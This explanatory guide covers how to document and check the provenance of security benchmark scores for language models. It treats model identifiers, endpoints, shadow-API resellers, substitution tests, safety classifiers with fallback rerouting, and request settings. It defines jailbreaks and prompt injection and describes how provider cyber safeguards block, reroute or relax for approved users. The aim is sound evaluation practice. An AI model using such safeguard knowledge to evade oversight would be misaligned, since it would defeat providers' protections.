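# How to record and check the provenance of security benchmark scores for language models

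## What a security benchmark score measures, and how it differs from a performance claim

A security benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to measure a language model's performance in computer security. Some benchmarks test what a model knows about security or can do, and others test how well it withstands attack. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, and companies look at them when they choose one. A score's provenance is its history: which model answered, how the evaluator accessed and prompted it, how the answers became a score, and what anyone changed afterwards. Official guidance on documenting provenance is recent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for public comment in January 2026. The draft describes consistent practices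 as "only beginning to emerge".

Most scores reach their readers as a bare sentence such as "model M scores 81% on benchmark B". Someone who has only that sentence does not know:

- which version of M answered, through whose service, and when;
- what text the evaluator sent along with each task, and what limits applied to the answer;
- which part of the answer the marking program read, and what it accepted as correct;
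- how many tasks M attempted, and how the evaluator counted the ones without a readable answer;
- whether anyone altered the software beforehand or the results afterwards;
- whether 81% is a good score or a bad one.

The harness is the software that sends the tasks to the model, collects the output and computes the score. When the model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools, the harness also includes the tools and the loop that keeps the model running. The API (application programming interface) is the service that receives the harness's requests over a network and returns the model's replies. Evaluators reach most commercial models this way because the companies do not distribute the models themselves.

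Two people who run "the same benchmark" may be using quite different harnesses, even when the test is simple to administer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared four widely used implementations of GPQA-Diamond, a science test of 198 multiple-choice questions. Their prompts were worded differently, and their default temperature (which controls how randomly the model chooses words) was 0, 0.5 or 1.0.

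### Two families of security benchmark

Skill benchmarks measure whether a model can do security work. The simplest consist of knowledge questions, usually multiple-choice. In capture-the-flag tasks, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden string, the flag, which proves that it got in. In other benchmarks, the model has to find the flaws in real or realistic software. The score is usually the share of tasks solved, although a few tasks report an average error, where lower is better.

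In benchmarks of resistance, the model is the target of the attack. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email. The usual score is the attack success rate, where lower is better for the defender. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks judged to have elicited the undesirable behaviour.

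A score of 81% on a skill benchmark means that the model solved about four tasks in five, while an attack success rate of 81% means that about four attacks in five succeeded. If the evaluator instead reports the share of attacks that failed, 81% is a fairly good defence. A model that declines to answer also loses a point on a skill benchmark but typically gains one on a jailbreak benchmark. These differences are a good reason to keep the families of benchmarks separate, as official guidance does. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, deals largely with capability evaluations and excludes safeguard testing from its scope.

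### From dataset to score

The most detailed account of how a security score comes about is an audit from September 2026 by four researchers at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, treat a benchmark as a chain of operations, each of which works on the output of the one before. For a benchmark b and a model m, they write the score as:

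S_b(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The formula reads from the inside out. In one task from CTI-Bench, a threat intelligence benchmark, the model receives the description of a known vulnerability and has to name the type of weakness behind it. D is the dataset, here 1,000 descriptions with their correct answers. P adds instructions to each description. I, the inference step, sends the result to the model and receives text in return. E searches that text for the code of a weakness type and compares it with the correct one. A turns the 1,000 marks into one percentage.

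Under these stages Berriche and colleagues list nine configuration fields, meaning settings that somebody has to choose before a number can come out.

| Stage | What happens | Configuration fields |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset (D) | Supplies tasks and correct answers | None of the nine |
| Prompt (P) | Turns a task into the text the model receives | Prompt template; chat formatting (how system instructions and user text are marked off from each other) |
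| Inference (I) | Produces the model's response | Decoding (how the model picks each next token, or word fragment); maximum new tokens; stop sequences (strings at which generation halts) |
| Extraction and scoring (E) | Turns the response into a mark | Extraction rule; scoring rule; denominator policy (which tasks count in the total when a response is missing or unreadable) |
| Aggregation (A) | Combines the marks into one figure | Aggregation rule |

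The nine fields describe a procedure, which can be run many times on many models. To identify one score, the evaluator must also record the dataset version, the exact model, the service that supplied it and the date. The nine fields and these details together form the run record, the stored description of one run. It includes the model, endpoint (the address and service through which the harness reached the model), parameters, scoring, task counts, code versions, changes and dates. One practical reason to keep a run record, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is that stored logs of prompts and answers may be impossible to interpret later without the model version, provider, code version and settings.

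The name of a benchmark determines fewer than half of the nine fields. Berriche and colleagues took eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 23 tasks and 48,662 scored questions in total, and compared the procedure in each benchmark's documentation with the procedure in its released code. Of the 72 settings (nine for each benchmark), 28 matched, 36 were undefined in the documentation, and eight differed between the documentation and the released material. Anyone who runs these benchmarks from the documentation alone has to choose the undefined settings themselves.

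The team then tested how much the choices matter. They ran 10 models: two proprietary, four general models with downloadable weights, and four that their makers had specialised for cybersecurity. Where they could, they changed a single field and held the rest fixed. They found 15 failure modes, which they define as recurring features of the procedure that can change a score without a change in the model's capability. One such choice can move a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. In one case the cause was a setting that stopped generation at the first line break, before the model had reached its answer. When the team ran everything through a common harness with standardised settings, nine of the 10 models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark.

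The 80-point figure comes from the extreme cases, many of which are breakdowns where the harness never received or never recognised an answer that the model was able to give. Typical effects can be far smaller. When the audit compared rival extraction rules, the largest gap was 79.7 points, but the median among affected models was 1.3. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with one open model on GPQA-Diamond and got averages between 74% and 80%, a spread too small to be statistically significant on 198 questions. I expect most single choices in a competent run to have little effect, but a reader cannot tell from the score alone whether a particular choice had a small effect or a large one.

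The audit has a narrower range than its formula. All eight benchmarks pose questions and mark answers; none sets an agent loose on a live system, and none attacks the model. Still, the formula carries over to resistance without much strain. In the notation of Chouldechova and colleagues, slightly adapted, an attack τ rewrites a harmful request x, the target system L responds, and a judge J returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. With one attempt at each of n requests, the attack success rate is:

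ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(xᵢ)), xᵢ)

The requests are the dataset, the attack is part of the prompt stage, running L under its particular settings is the inference stage, and the judge handles extraction and scoring. The record also needs an entry for how the attack was developed, which skill benchmarks don't need. An attacker may have tuned τ against the target itself, or tuned it against another model and then reused it on the target, and these are different tests of the target.

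### Measured results and performance claims

A measured result is a statement that a particular run, under stated settings, produced a particular number. A performance claim is a statement that a model has some level of skill or resistance beyond that run. "Model M scores 81% on benchmark B" can be either, and writers switch between the two without noticing.

Chouldechova and colleagues use an invented example to distinguish three kinds of claim. A team tries two jailbreaks on one system, and the new one succeeds in 65% of attacks while the old one succeeds in 40%. The claim that the new jailbreak succeeded more often in those attacks is descriptive and indisputable. The claim that it would also succeed more often on other harmful requests is inferential, and it needs statistics and a clear idea of what "other requests" covers. The claim that the new jailbreak is superior is evaluative, and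 it also depends on whether success rate is a sensible measure of superiority.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to know because the benchmark contains only a sample of those questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

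A score's sampling error depends on the number of questions. If each answer is either right or wrong and the questions are a fair sample, the standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1−p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For a score of 81%, that is 7.7 points either way on 100 questions, 3.4 points on 500 and 0.4 points on 30,000. Berriche and colleagues computed similar intervals in their audit by resampling the questions, with roughly 7.5 points either way on their smallest benchmark, of 100 questions, and 0.4 on their largest, of 30,000. These intervals cover only the error from sampling questions, not the effect of a different prompt or extraction rule. The audit's rank changes were too consistent across the resampled questions for sampling error to explain them.

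Whether a score can be traced to a run is a separate question from whether that run supports a claim about the model. A well-documented score can come from a run that doesn't support the claim, and a run may support the claim even if poor records prevent a reader from tracing the score to it. People tend to overlook this difference and treat a well-documented score as a well-supported one.

A benchmark score can be fully traceable and still be nearly worthless as evidence of a model's performance. Suppose an evaluator runs five tasks to check that a new harness works, and the model solves four. The evaluator keeps the model version, all settings, the raw responses and the code, so another person could check the 80% score line by line. But four successes in five are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to above 99%. Even that range assumes the five tasks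 were a fair sample, which tasks chosen to test software seldom are. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to begin with smoke tests like this one, and to tag the logs so that nobody later mistakes a debugging run for the final one.

Suppose a company tests its model on 10,000 well-chosen tasks, marks the answers carefully, and publishes only the score, 81%. The sampling error is under one point. The run may be excellent evidence, and the company may be right to believe its claims about the model. Outsiders cannot check, because nothing connects the published score to a model version, a prompt or a marking rule. *The Missing Metadata in Most Language-Model Claims* points out that when the method is missing, readers have to rely on the publisher's reputation. That reputation is sometimes deserved, but it is a different kind of evidence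 from a record of how the score was produced.

### Provenance and validity

A large, traceable run can still fail to support the claim people want to make with it, because the benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. Psychologists discuss this problem under the term construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity for language models as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon the benchmark is aimed at. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a capability is a theoretical quantity. Nobody can measure "skill at vulnerability analysis" directly, so evaluators can only measure performance on tasks and argue that the tasks reflect the skill.

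Benchmark papers often omit this argument. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, and only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that the benchmark was valid in this sense. In comparing results, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The review did not include cybersecurity benchmarks, so these percentages may not apply to them, but the audit by Berriche and colleagues gives some reason to worry. In four of the eight benchmarks they audited, more than 95% of the questions tested recall of knowledge, and hardly any tested analysis. A high score on one of these four, even with a flawless provenance record, is evidence that the model remembers security facts but only weak evidence that it could investigate an incident. Berriche and colleagues also found that a single dimension accounted for 95.25% of the variance in scores across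 all 23 tasks, which suggests that most of the tasks rank models by general ability and reveal little about particular security skills.

Resistance benchmarks can also fail to measure safety. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine an evaluator who defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A program could apply this precise definition without error, yet the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety. Real studies use more relevant definitions, but most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusing harmful requests, and researchers increasingly question whether the two are the same.

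Provenance and validity thus need separate checks, and a good result on one should not count towards the other. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, follow a similar policy in their scheme for reporting evaluations. They compute four separate signals, for reproducibility, completeness of reporting, provenance and comparability, and give no overall grade. (Their "provenance" is narrower than the sense used here: it covers who reported a result and what risks the benchmark carries.)

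The two checks are not fully independent, though, because you need a record to find out what a run measured. One model in the Qatar audit scored 0.3% on a benchmark called SecEval. The team had kept the raw responses, which showed that every request had failed and the model had never answered a question. The score came from the marking program occasionally finding the correct letter in the error messages.

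## Recording which model answered: identifier, endpoint and safeguards

The record has to establish which model answered. Usually one does, though none did in the SecEval run. The name published beside a score is normally the one the evaluator put in the request, and it may not identify the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) that produced the answers. The name may be an alias, or the request may have gone through a reseller, a host that compresses the weights to save memory, or a safety filter that routes it to a different model.

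| Field | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Requested model name, copied exactly | Confusion with a sibling, such as a smaller edition | Which version stood behind the name |
| Model name in the server's response | An unnoticed switch to another model, if the provider reports switches | Whether the reported name is true |
| Alias or snapshot | With a snapshot, a later change of version under the same name | Changes in how the provider runs that version |
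| Provider | Confusion between companies that host the same model | Which software and hardware the provider used |
| Endpoint address and API version | A hidden reseller, or a different interface to the same model | What happens behind the address |
| Region or deployment | Confusion between data centres, or between a customer's own installations | Changes within one region or deployment |
| Run date, with start and end times | Versions released after the run | Which version answered, if several were in service |
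| Commit hash (open weights) | Later edits to the published files | How the host loaded the files |
| Numerical precision (open weights) | Unnoticed compression of the weights | Differences between serving programs |
| Serving engine and version (open weights) | Bugs and default settings of other engines | Small effects of the hardware |
| Access tier and filter state | Blocks and fallbacks that nobody noticed | How the filter reaches its decisions |

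### Aliases, snapshots and the run date

An alias is a model name that the provider can point to new weights, while a snapshot is a name or hash fixed to one version. OpenAI uses both in Daybreak, a programme with two tiers, Blue and Red, that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Daybreak Red*, `gpt-daybreak-red-latest` is an alias whose default snapshot in September 2026 was `gpt-5.6-cyber`.

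When OpenAI releases a better security model, it can put that model behind the same alias. The evaluator's code stays the same and the requests still succeed, but the next run tests a different model. If the evaluator recorded only the alias, and the server's response repeated it, the evaluator can identify the model only from the run date, and only if the provider publishes the dates on which it moved the alias. The alias can also move during a long run, so the record needs the run's start and end times, not just the date of the report.

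For some aliases, even the date is not enough to identify the model. OpenAI warns in *Cybersecurity checks* that the model an alias resolves to can change and also depends on the customer's approved access. Two teams that send the same alias on the same day may therefore reach different models. The exact spelling also matters, because OpenAI's pages give the Red alias as `gpt-daybreak-red-latest`, `daybreak-red-latest` and `gpt-daybreak-red`, and an outsider cannot assume that all three will always resolve to the same model.

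The simple remedy is to request a snapshot, which OpenAI offers so that customers can lock in one version. The difference between versions can be considerable. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, had 24 combinations of model and agent software search a production codebase for vulnerabilities. Two of the models were dated versions of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The 0423 version found an average of 69 confirmed vulnerabilities per run, and reviewers rejected or could not confirm 26.3% of its security reports. The 0813 version found 50, with a rate of 5.5%. Someone who prefers few false alarms would choose the later version and someone who wants the most findings would choose the earlier one, yet "DeepSeek V4 Pro" describes both. (Each average rests on two runs, and results varied a lot between runs, so the exact gap is uncertain.)

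A recorded name can also become outdated. In the same study, Galea Curmi and Wilde tested GLM-5.3-Flash while its developer was offering it anonymously as "Ox Alpha". A record of such a run should keep the name the harness sent and add the later one, with evidence that both refer to the same model.

A snapshot fixes the version but not everything about the service. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes substitution, where a provider swaps one model for another, from changes at an endpoint that the provider still regards as serving the same model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor for small changes of the second kind. It repeatedly requests a single token and compares the average log probabilities (the logarithms of the chances that the model assigns to possible next tokens). The monitor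 can detect a change as small as one step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. An evaluator could run it before and after a benchmark if the API returns log probabilities.

### From the request to the weights

A customer can often reach the same proprietary model through several companies. AWS, for example, documents how to call GPT-5.6 Cyber through its Bedrock service using OpenAI's own software library. The customer changes the access key and the address, and uses the model name `openai.gpt-5.6-cyber`. The new address contains the region (us-east-2) and the API version (v1). The library reads the address from the computer's settings, so the address may not appear in the evaluator's script. The record should therefore include the address that the harness actually used. Some cloud services also let customers name their own deployment and send that name with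 each request. The record must then state which model version the name refers to.

The version and type of API can also affect the score. Epoch AI cites a report by Minimax that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a test of agents, through the company's own API than through the widely used Chat Completions format.

A changed address can also lead to an unofficial reseller. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs. These services sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they send the requests. Researchers use them when the official service is too expensive or unavailable in their country. In code from papers at two major conferences, the team found 92 projects that used language model APIs, 21 of which used a shadow API. A wider search found 17 such services in the code of 187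 papers.

Zhang and colleagues then tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. Eleven failed an identity check, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through each of the resellers. In safety tests, some harmfulness scores were about 0.23 points below the official figure and others were nearly double it. A jailbreak study that relied on these services could therefore make the named model look safer or more vulnerable than it is. The gaps alone do not prove that the services substituted other models, since an unstable service can also produce bad answers. The results also cover only three of the 17 services. Four of the 17 have since closed, so nobody can repeat the runs made through them.

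Anyone with suitable hardware can serve a model with open weights, and routers such as OpenRouter pass each request to one of several hosts. Unless the evaluator chooses a host, different tasks in the same run may go to different hosts.

Hosts also differ in numerical precision, the number of bits they use to store each weight. Rounding a model with 27 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the memory it needs from 54 gigabytes to 13.5. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, sorted 36 endpoints that offered one of two open models through OpenRouter. Ten of them served weights at roughly 4 bits, openly added their own system prompt, or ignored the temperature the customer had requested. The other 26 advertised 8 or 16 bits or gave no precision, so a record may have to list the precision as unknown.

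Epoch AI considers bugs and instability at the provider the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for new models. It ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, keeping everything else constant, and every model's score varied with the host. Some hosts refused requests because of heavy traffic. Others returned empty or truncated answers (their limits on answer length belong with the request parameters). OpenRouter failed to pass one model's reasoning-effort setting correctly to Amazon Bedrock, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels.

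The experiment by Epoch counted requests that still failed after several retries as wrong answers, which makes unreliable hosts look worse than they would in Epoch's normal published results. Epoch also found that the software around an agent affects agent benchmark results more than any other part of the setup. But evaluators choose that software, while a provider's bug can affect a run without their knowledge.

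To limit this problem, Galea Curmi and Wilde assigned each OpenRouter model to one host, turned off automatic transfer to other hosts, and recorded the returned host and model name. One model, Qwen 3.8 (27B), still changed hosts between its two runs, from Venice to CoreWeave, which handled tool calls in a different format. Because the researchers had recorded the hosts, they could warn readers that the change might have affected the comparison.

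An evaluator who runs open weights on local hardware has to record what a host would otherwise control. Developers sometimes replace the files in a public repository without renaming the model, so the record needs the commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the files, including the weights and the chat template that formats the conversation. It also needs the name and version of the serving engine, the program that loads the weights and generates the answer, such as vLLM or SGLang, because engines have bugs that their developers fix in later versions. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) defines a shared format for evaluation results with separate fields for the hosting platform and the engine, since the same weights can score differently on different platforms or engines.

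### Tests for a substituted model

The model name in a response is only the provider's claim about which model answered. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes several ways that claim can be wrong. A provider may save money by answering with a smaller model or a compressed copy, or may send requests to another model when the advertised one is overloaded. A dishonest provider could also recognise benchmark questions and use the advertised model only for those.

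*API-TAIL* is a recent test for this, designed for models whose weights are public. The auditor needs only the text of the answers and a trusted local copy of the model:

1. Send 200 different prompts to the endpoint and keep one answer to each.
2. Use the local copy to calculate how surprising each answer is. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the local model gives it.
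3. Turn the surprisal of each answer into a standard score.
4. Find the temperature at which these scores add up to approximately zero.
5. Count the answers that still score above 3, and flag the endpoint if there are too many.

For an answer of L tokens, the standard score at temperature T is:

z(T) = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of token t, and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal at that point under the local model. An answer written by the claimed model should have a score near zero. If the scores were exactly normally distributed, about 1 in 740 genuine answers would score above 3.

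Step 4 accounts for legitimate differences between hosts. One host may use a higher temperature or discourage repetition, which shifts how surprising all the answers are. Adjusting the temperature largely removes this shift. If a substitute model handles one request in ten, a few individual answers remain unusual at any temperature. To set the threshold for how many unusual answers are too many, the researchers generated answers with the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. They chose a threshold at which no more than 5% of simulated audits of the genuine model would fail under any of these configurations.

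On real answers from the 26 ordinary endpoints, the method raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. In tests that replaced one answer in ten with a cheaper model's answer, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

The test performed worst when the substitute was a close relative of the claimed model. When Qwen3.6-27B, served by its own developer, stood in for Qwen3.8-27B under the provider's default settings, the test detected none of the substitutions if one answer in ten came from the older model, and only 7% if one in four did. When another company served the same older model, the test detected 69% at one in ten. A failed audit is therefore a good reason to distrust an endpoint, but an endpoint can pass while using the previous release for some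 of its answers.

An older method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), compares the endpoint's answers with many answers generated locally. *API-TAIL* tested an adapted version of this method, which detected none of the one-in-ten substitutions. The 2025 paper had validated the original on other cases, including compressed weights and full replacement of the model. *API-TAIL*'s result also deserves some caution because the paper proposes a rival test.

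These methods cannot test a proprietary model directly, because the auditor has no local copy. *KBF* (2026) instead compares a reseller with the developer's official API. It uses questions at the edge of the model's knowledge, chosen because the official model answers them consistently and, where useful, because a cheaper model answers them differently. Across 16 endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense, and it raised no false alarms in 16 checks of the genuine model. A match shows that the reseller and the official service behave alike on these questions, but not which snapshot the official service was running.

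### Filters, rerouting and fallback in security work

The same request to write an exploit can come from a criminal, a defender or a benchmark. Providers therefore use classifiers to screen their strongest models' inputs and outputs for dangerous content. Depending on the service, a flagged request may return an error, an empty answer or an answer from a weaker model.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how classifiers can decline requests to models including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. If a classifier declines a request before the model has written anything, the response has no text but carries status code 200, the normal code for success. A harness that only checks for errors will score the empty text as if the model itself had declined. The `stop_reason` field in such a response is "refusal", and a second field gives the category, such as "cyber". Anthropic acknowledges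 that harmless security work can also trigger the cyber classifier.

Customers can have the API retry a declined request on another Claude model. The `model` field of the response then names the model that produced the returned answer, and `usage.iterations` lists every attempt. In a streamed response, which arrives piece by piece, the second model can continue from the text the first had already written, so one answer can contain text from both models.

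Agent runs need particular care because a single task involves many requests. After a conversation falls back once, Anthropic sends its later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those responses don't contain the block that normally marks a switch, so a harness that counts these blocks will undercount fallback responses. The fallback setting also doesn't apply to model calls that a tool makes itself, so some calls in a task may fall back while others stop.

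According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including files and search results as well as the prompt, and cyber flags may cause a switch to Opus 4.8. An agent given a harmlessly worded task could therefore change models partway through if it opens a file of exploit code.

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex, it rerouted suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. The API request logs showed which model had responded, but at first only an early test version of the command-line program displayed a notice when traffic was rerouted. The checks initially applied to whole accounts, so one suspicious task could affect harmless ones on the same account.

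On OpenAI's API, requests that trigger the safeguards on its cyber models may return the error code `cyber_policy`. If suspicious activity exceeds a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily suspend access, in some cases for the customer's whole organisation. A benchmark made of attack tasks could cross that threshold partway through, and every later task would then fail because of the earlier ones. The record therefore has to preserve the error codes and the order of the requests.

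Approved access changes what a model will do, but "trusted access" is too vague a description for the record. OpenAI reports in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of a set of cybersecurity requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's general model, completed 1.5% with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a different model, so its higher rate reflects special training as well as looser safeguards. Blue access alone made almost no difference on these requests, but a reader who saw only "approved account" in the record might expect a large one.

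Approval for reduced safeguards may have no effect unless the request activates it. For API requests to GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI reduces cyber refusals only when a customer with Red approval uses the Responses API and sets the parameter `access_programs.cyber`. The same customer gets standard safeguards through Chat Completions. In Codex and ChatGPT Work, the customer needs an approved workspace, a supported client and a separate Daybreak control. The record therefore needs to include the approval tier, the interface and the setting sent with the request.

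Where fallback occurs, the score combines two models. If the fallback model answers a fraction f of the tasks, the overall score is:

S = (1 − f) × s₁ + f × s₂

s₁ is the requested model's score on the tasks it kept, and s₂ is the fallback model's score on the tasks it received. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks. The requested model answers 150 and solves 135 of them, or 90%, while the fallback model answers the other 50 and solves 20, or 40%. The published score would be 77.5%. The 90% is not the requested model's score on the benchmark either, because the classifier decided which tasks it kept. Those it lost may have been unusually hard, or simply more explicit about attacking something.

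An evaluator who wants to measure one model should turn fallback off and report the blocked requests. Someone who wants to know what a customer receives can leave fallback on, but should name both models beside the score. On a benchmark of resistance, an attack success rate measured through a filtered endpoint applies to the model together with its classifier, not to the same model with reduced safeguards.

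For the run as a whole, the record should contain the access tier, the product or API, the safeguard settings in the request, and any fallback models that the evaluator allowed. For each request, the harness should log:

- the time, the requested model and the model named in the response;
- the host, if a router chose it;
- the stop reason or error code, and the refusal category where there is one;
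- every attempt within the request, including attempts that produced no answer.

Anyone can use these entries to calculate how many tasks the filter blocked and how many each model answered. If a provider doesn't report its filter decisions, the evaluator should enter "unknown" rather than "no filter", because the evidence cannot show that there was no filter.

### Two checkpoints under one name

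The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a cyber range where a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, it reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model's weights, and training can continue between checkpoints.

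These two results look contradictory if only the model's name is recorded. One reader might quote 30% and another 60% for "Claude Mythos Preview", and a database that merges entries with the same name would show 9 of 20, or 45%, which describes neither checkpoint. A checkpoint identifier would keep the results separate. If AISI had received no identifier, the run dates and the developer's delivery dates would be needed to tell them apart.

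Ten attempts with each checkpoint are too few to conclude that the newer one is twice as good. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and from about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, chance would split the nine successes at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

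The newer checkpoint may well be better, since further training is usually meant to improve a model. But readers can attribute even a significant difference in scores to the weights only if the rest of the setup is the same in both records: the version of the range, the agent software, the limits on each attempt and the state of the filters.

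## Recording what was asked: prompts, request parameters and agent settings

Besides identifying the model, the record must show what the evaluator asked it to do. Along with the task, the harness sends standing instructions, limits on the answer and settings for how the model chooses its words. The server fills in its own values for anything the harness leaves out.

| Field | What it does | What to record |
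|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before the task | The full text, or a hash of a stored copy |
| Chat template | Joins the instructions, the task and any earlier turns into the text the model reads | The template's version, or the API format for a hosted model |
| Temperature | Controls how often the model departs from its most likely next token | The value sent, or "not sent" |
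| Top-p and top-k | Exclude unlikely tokens from the choice | The values sent, or "not sent" |
| Seed | Makes the random choices repeatable | The value, or a note that the service offers none |
| Maximum output tokens | Cuts the answer off at a set length | The limit, and whether reasoning counts towards it |
| Stop sequences | End the answer when a given string appears | Every string, including invisible ones such as line breaks |
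| Reasoning effort | Controls how much the model reasons before it answers | The level in each run |
| Attempts | Give the model several tries at a task | The number of tries and the rule for combining them |

Temperature works on the raw scores that the model gives to every possible next token. If token i has the raw score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with raw scores of 2 and 1. The model picks the higher-scoring token 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so servers instead always take the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. Top-k limits the choice to the k most likely tokens, and top-p limits it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

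The entry for attempts needs to include both the number of attempts at each task and the rule for scoring them. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving any task on any one attempt, and gets five independent attempts at each. Its average success rate is 20%, but its score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, if one success in five is enough, and 6% if the rule requires at least three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which shrinks these gaps. For example, a model that always solves one task in five and never solves the others scores 20% under all three rules. CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications, repeats each setting five times and reports success with one attempt and with five. The same arithmetic applies to a jailbreak benchmark that lets the attacker try again.

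Reasoning effort can change between runs if the evaluator leaves it to the software. In the vulnerability study by Galea Curmi and Wilde, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 ran at "high" effort in the first run and at the software's default, equivalent to "max", in the second. The number of confirmed vulnerabilities rose from 35 to 64 for Opus 4.8 but fell from 68 to 62 for Opus 4.6, so it is hard to attribute either change to the effort setting. Readers can tell that each model's published average combines two settings only because the researchers recorded the effort for each run.

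### Documented, sent and applied settings

One run can have three sets of settings: those in the paper or documentation, those the harness sends, and those the server applies. The score comes from the settings the server applies, which are the effective parameters.

A benchmark's documentation and code often disagree or leave out details. The paper for SECURE, one of the eight benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, gives a temperature of 0.7, but its creators released no code that sends that value to the model. RedSage-Bench comes with two example configurations with different temperatures and token limits. None of the eight benchmarks defines its stop sequences in its documentation.

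The server can also fail to follow the settings in the request. Epoch AI found that three hosts (SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras) cut answers off below the requested token limit. Reasoning models may need a high limit. For example, gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond. Hosts also differ in which sampling parameters they support, so a correct value in the evaluator's script may have no effect.

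To get as close as possible to the effective parameters, the harness should log the request after the client library has assembled it, because the library may add or remove settings. It should also log every setting returned in the response, the number of output tokens and the reason generation ended. If answers keep ending at the same length below the requested limit, the server is probably applying a lower one. If the server gives no evidence of a value, the entry should be "unknown".

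Many papers reduce all this to a phrase such as "greedy decoding" or "default settings". In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) scored papers on how fully they described their runs. "Greedy decoding" earned only partial credit because it leaves out the serving engine, the token limit and the rule for combining attempts. Engines handle stop sequences and batches of requests differently, so the same model can behave differently on each, even with greedy decoding. Only two of the twelve papers earned full credit for their inference settings. One auditor scored the papers in a single pass, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that a reasonable auditor could disagree with their rule on greedy decoding.

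"Default settings" is even less specific, because defaults vary by program and can change over time. The GPQA-Diamond implementations that Epoch AI compared differed in other settings as well as default temperature. In one of them, OpenAI's simple-evals, the default system prompt depends on the model. Several OpenAI models get one short sentence, two Claude models get a long prompt, and reasoning models get none.

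### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

Even with greedy decoding, which picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling at random, the same input can produce slightly different scores from one run to the next. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, but (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0.

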